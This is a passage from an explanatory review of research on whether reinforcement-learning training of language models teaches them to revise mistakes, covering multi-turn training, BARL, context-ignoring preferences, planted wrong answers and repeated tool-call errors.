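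A more serious confound for a test of ERM is that training allowed one attempt and testing allowed five, so the task changed as well as the questions. As in the one-guess version of the image-guessing game, the return in single-attempt training doesn't depend on what the model would do after a mistake. The experiment shows that this training can leave a model poor at revising its answers, but not that maximising average training return fails when the model is trained and tested on the same task.

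### Practice with several attempts

Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained models on the five-attempt task itself. After each wrong answer, the program added a message such as "try again" and let the model continue. They gave less reward for a right answer the later it came, and subtracted a penalty for repeated answers. During this training, the share of answers that were not repeats rose from 80% to over 90%.

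Multi-turn accuracy was up to 14% higher with multi-turn training than with single-attempt training. On held-out maths questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% with multi-turn training and 79.7% with single-attempt training. But these scores measured different things, because the single-attempt model gave five independent answers to each question, while the multi-turn model answered in sequence and was told which answers had failed. When the researchers tested all their models over five turns, the largest relative gain was a little over 6%.

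The models also remained far from using process of elimination. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, has four options per question, so a model that never repeated an option would always succeed within five turns, but the 3-billion-parameter model scored 85.2% after training with five attempts.

This improvement partly supports ERM, because apart from the penalty for repeats, the training still maximised average return on a fixed collection of questions. The model learned to revise because it kept making mistakes it could learn from. Training used eight questions in each of 200 steps, or 1,600 in all, so the model had little opportunity to memorise answers by repetition. The model therefore probably kept the incentive to revise that the agent in the image-guessing game lost.

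Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, allowing either one attempt per problem or several. When tested over eight attempts with feedback, the models reached similar accuracy. When they had to answer without feedback, those trained with several attempts did worse. This weakness was smaller when the reward fell with each extra attempt, from 1 on the first to 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. With a constant reward, a correct answer counted as much on the last attempt as on the first, so training did little to encourage answering correctly straight away.

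The two studies conflict less than you would expect from their titles, because GSM8K leaves little room for improvement. Even in the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose only from 93.0% to 95.3% with multi-turn training.

Liu, Song and colleagues compared eight turns of feedback with eight separate answers at a reported sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. The eight separate answers would then be practically identical, so their score would reflect only the first answer. If so, the single-attempt model gained almost nothing from seven further turns, as one would expect if it kept repeating itself. The other models had weaker first answers but made up the difference in later turns.

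### Memorised answers and skipped reasoning

In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual training objective doesn't encourage a model to reconsider its steps. If the model can already produce the recorded answer to a training question, taking a wrong step and correcting it can't earn a higher return than taking the right step immediately, and it uses more tokens. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a deterministic policy can achieve the highest possible training return without ever reflecting.

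When later rewards count for less, reflecting on a known question strictly lowers the return. If there is no discounting and the length limit leaves room for a correction, reflecting and answering from memory earn the same return, so the theorem shows that the objective permits memorisation, but not that it favours it. The PPO training in the "try again" study used no discounting between tokens.

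The second theorem uses a tree. The agent starts at the top, goes left or right twice, and reaches one of four endpoints. Exactly one endpoint gives a reward of 1, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A policy that goes down the tree once succeeds with probability ¼, whichever route it takes. An adaptive policy, which returns to the top after a failure and tries a different endpoint, always succeeds eventually, so its expected return is 1 and it is Bayes-optimal. With d levels, the expected returns are 1/2ᵈ and 1, so at ten levels the adaptive policy's return is 1,024 times as high.

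But the comparison is uneven because the proof covers only one trip down the tree for the memoryless policy, although the problem allows returns to the top. More trips wouldn't help a deterministic memoryless policy, which would reach the same endpoint every time, but they would help a random one. It would succeed 68% of the time with four endpoints and four trips, and 63% of the time with 1,024 of each. The exponential gap therefore holds for deterministic memoryless policies but not for memoryless policies in general.

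Language models differ from the agent in the tree in two ways. A language model's state contains everything it has written, so it can in principle avoid an endpoint it has already tried. It also has to infer partway through a maths problem whether its current approach has failed, whereas the agent in the tree gets a reliable signal at every endpoint.

In an experiment in the same paper that bears more directly on ERM, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO over several passes through the questions, but limited its responses to 32 tokens. The model learned to skip its reasoning and write only the final answer. It eventually matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but did much worse on the test questions.

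Two models with the same training accuracy can therefore generalise very differently, as in the cross-shaped grid. This doesn't show that better generalisation required accepting a lower training return. The 32-token limit ruled out long reasoning from the start, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training would converge on memorised answers, and training with 1,024 tokens available did not. The test questions came from different collections than the training questions, so the distribution may also have shifted.

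### A method that weighs several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative called BARL. For each training question, the model writes five solutions. Each solution's answer defines a hypothetical environment in which that answer is correct, and the recorded answer defines a sixth. BARL values each reasoning step by its average usefulness across these environments. An environment gets more weight if the model currently assigns its answer a high probability, and less if the rewards expected in that environment have differed from the actual ones. This encourages the model to switch approach when the actual rewards contradict an answer that had seemed plausible.

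The first test of the idea was a toy task. The agent is prompted with one of three symbols, 0, 1 or 2, and has to write it three times in a row within 29 steps, just enough for all 27 possible triplets. The prompt was always 0 or 1 in training and always 2 in the test. The agent trained in the ordinary way wrote the triplets it had memorised and failed on the new symbol, while the agent trained with BARL moved on to untried triplets and usually succeeded.

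The example illustrates memorisation well but is weak evidence about ERM on a fair sample, because the test prompt never appeared in training. BARL also rewarded the agent for each new triplet among its candidates, so the designers built the useful habit into the training signal.

The improvements on mathematics were small. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks. The "progress" method adds a reward whenever a step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer.

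| Starting model | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

For the two Qwen models, more than half of BARL's advantage over GRPO also appears with the progress reward, which doesn't involve competing hypotheses. The hypotheses could therefore explain at most the remaining 0.6 or 0.7 points. The researchers also chose the version with the best average accuracy from each model's training run, so all the scores partly reflect luck. BARL had a larger advantage in efficiency, needing up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO to reach a given accuracy.

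BARL's candidate answers are a rough substitute for a posterior. Zhang and colleagues first tried to represent uncertainty with ensembles of value estimates, as APE-V does. This failed, probably because the ensemble members shared most of their parameters and so didn't differ enough. Fully separate networks might have worked better but would have needed much more compute to train.

### A fixed preference from unbalanced tasks

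Training can also teach a model to disregard information it needs. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) analyses a problem with two contexts and two actions. In the first context, action 1 earns 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent sees the context, so the best policy always earns 0.6.

The agent's preference for action 1 is the sum of a part that depends on the context and a part that doesn't. If both contexts are equally common in training, the part that doesn't depend on context stays at zero and the agent learns to use the context. If the first context is more common, the early updates also build up a general preference for action 1, which can outweigh the evidence for action 2 in the second context. In a simulation where the first context made up 80% of training, the agent still favoured action 1 in both contexts after 800,000 updates.

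Chen and colleagues prove that the agent's fixed preference doesn't last if the parameters can grow without limit, because the part that depends on context eventually outweighs it. With a mild penalty on large parameters, the agent can settle on the fixed preference permanently. In their calculations, this happened when one context made up 70% or more of training, but not at 60%.

An agent with the fixed preference has failed to find the training-optimal policy, which would use the context. With an 80–20 mix, always choosing action 1 earns 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 in training and on new episodes with the same mix, only 0.04 less than the optimal policy. If the mix reverses at test time, the agent earns 0.44, which is 0.16 less than the optimal policy. The proof therefore explains how reward training can produce an agent that ignores context, but it isn't an example of ERM choosing the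 wrong policy.

### Mistakes that are already in the conversation

Several studies from 2026 examine models that persist in earlier errors, but most don't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes how models commit to an answer before they have all the information and then fail to update it. The proposed remedy is itself a form of reinforcement learning, which uses the model's answers to the complete question to guide its behaviour over several turns.

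Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, placed wrong answers in the conversation and asked ten models to solve the problem, without telling them the answers were wrong. On spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own, and by 39% when it came from the user. On graduate-level science questions, when seven smaller models got a question wrong, they mostly repeated the wrong answer they had been shown, and did so more often the more times it appeared.

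These comparisons show the effect of the planted answers, not of the models' training. A smaller part of the study compares models before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows their accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, when the user suggests a wrong answer.

| Model | Before | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6% | 14.4% | 91.5% |
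| Gemma 2 2B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 93.0% | 94.5% |

Ordinary training made one of the three small models far more suggestible, made another less suggestible, and left the third almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning can't be a general explanation for the problem.

The last column shows that models can learn to ignore wrong answers. But Nam and colleagues found that learning to do so didn't reliably help a model correct its own mistakes over several attempts. As in the guessing game, a model that can already produce the right answer can ignore a planted mistake, so it gets no practice at revising.

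In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied agents that call software tools. When a call fails, the surrounding program normally adds the call and its error message to the conversation. In six small models, this raised the probability of repeating the failed call, measured among four candidate calls, from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. By this measure, 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in the conversation, where the model could copy it.

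Deleting the failed call put the model back in exactly the situation that had produced the mistake, and the rate of exact repeats rose 2.6-fold. The agent that keeps walking into the same wall in a new maze fails for the same reason. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. All six models had already been instruction-tuned, and the study didn't compare them with versions from before or after reinforcement learning.

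### Learning to recover under ordinary reward

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what reinforcement learning adds. It compares a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training on tasks with many turns, placing both versions in identical situations. The tasks include FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, and writing and revising code.

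In a general sample of situations, the trained model chose the better action slightly less than half the time. After a wrong action was deliberately inserted, it chose the better action in about two thirds of cases. When both models continued from such an error, the trained model finished the task 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the original model. In the coding task, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%.

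Training for average return can therefore teach an agent to recover from errors without a posterior or an ensemble, provided that the agent can make and correct errors within a training episode.

As the agent learned to recover in the coding task, its reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331, but the average quality of its single steps fell by 0.097. When few turns were available, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. The agent had apparently adapted to the number of turns it had in training, much as the single-attempt models had adapted to having only one attempt. Zhu and colleagues found that varying the number of turns in training improved performance across different turn limits.

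Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to apply what it learns in one task to the next. In their version of FrozenLake, each of four buttons moves the player in a different direction, and the model has to work out which does what because the assignment changes between environments. The model attempts four maps in each environment and writes itself a note after each map. Training raised its success rate from 18% to 45% on the first map and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. Success on the first map can't rise much further, because a player who doesn't know the buttons may fall into a hole on the first move. The model faces this uncertainty in every training episode, so training rewards it for finding out what the buttons do.

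Models that reason at length may learn a form of revision even from single-answer training. Zhang and colleagues note that models trained only on the correctness of their final answers have begun to backtrack and correct earlier steps. Such a model can try several approaches before giving its final answer, and only that answer affects its reward. Training can therefore reward revision within an answer without giving the model practice at revising from one answer to the next.

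However, phrases such as "let's reconsider" are not good evidence of useful revision. In the same paper, an untrained model used them more often than the model trained with BARL, but it solved fewer problems.

How much a model learns from reinforcement learning also depends on what it could do beforehand. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, applied GRPO to three models with limited ability to reason in Korean. They then showed the trained models wrong solutions to problems the models had previously failed. In five of six tests, the models corrected themselves in 10% of cases or fewer. In the sixth, which used harder problems, Qwen3-8B did so in 29% of cases. Reinforcement learning worked considerably better after other training had improved the models' reasoning in Korean.

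A larger comparison suggests that the strongest models can revise reliably when the feedback is precise. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words. After each draft, a program listed everything that was still wrong, and the model could revise up to eight times. Averaged over three types of requirement, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.0%, and the weakest model 17.4%. Size alone did not determine success, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.8% and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 56.0%.

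Depending on the type of requirement, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. To test whether the conversation history caused this repetition, the researchers took two models that had begun to repeat themselves and removed everything except the task, the current draft and its feedback. The models then produced new drafts more often, by 42 and 49 percentage points, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points. Most of the new drafts were still wrong, so stopping the repetition solves only part of the problem.

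Jiang and colleagues did not separate reinforcement learning from the other stages of training, so their results show that language models can avoid repeated errors, but not which part of the training prevents them.
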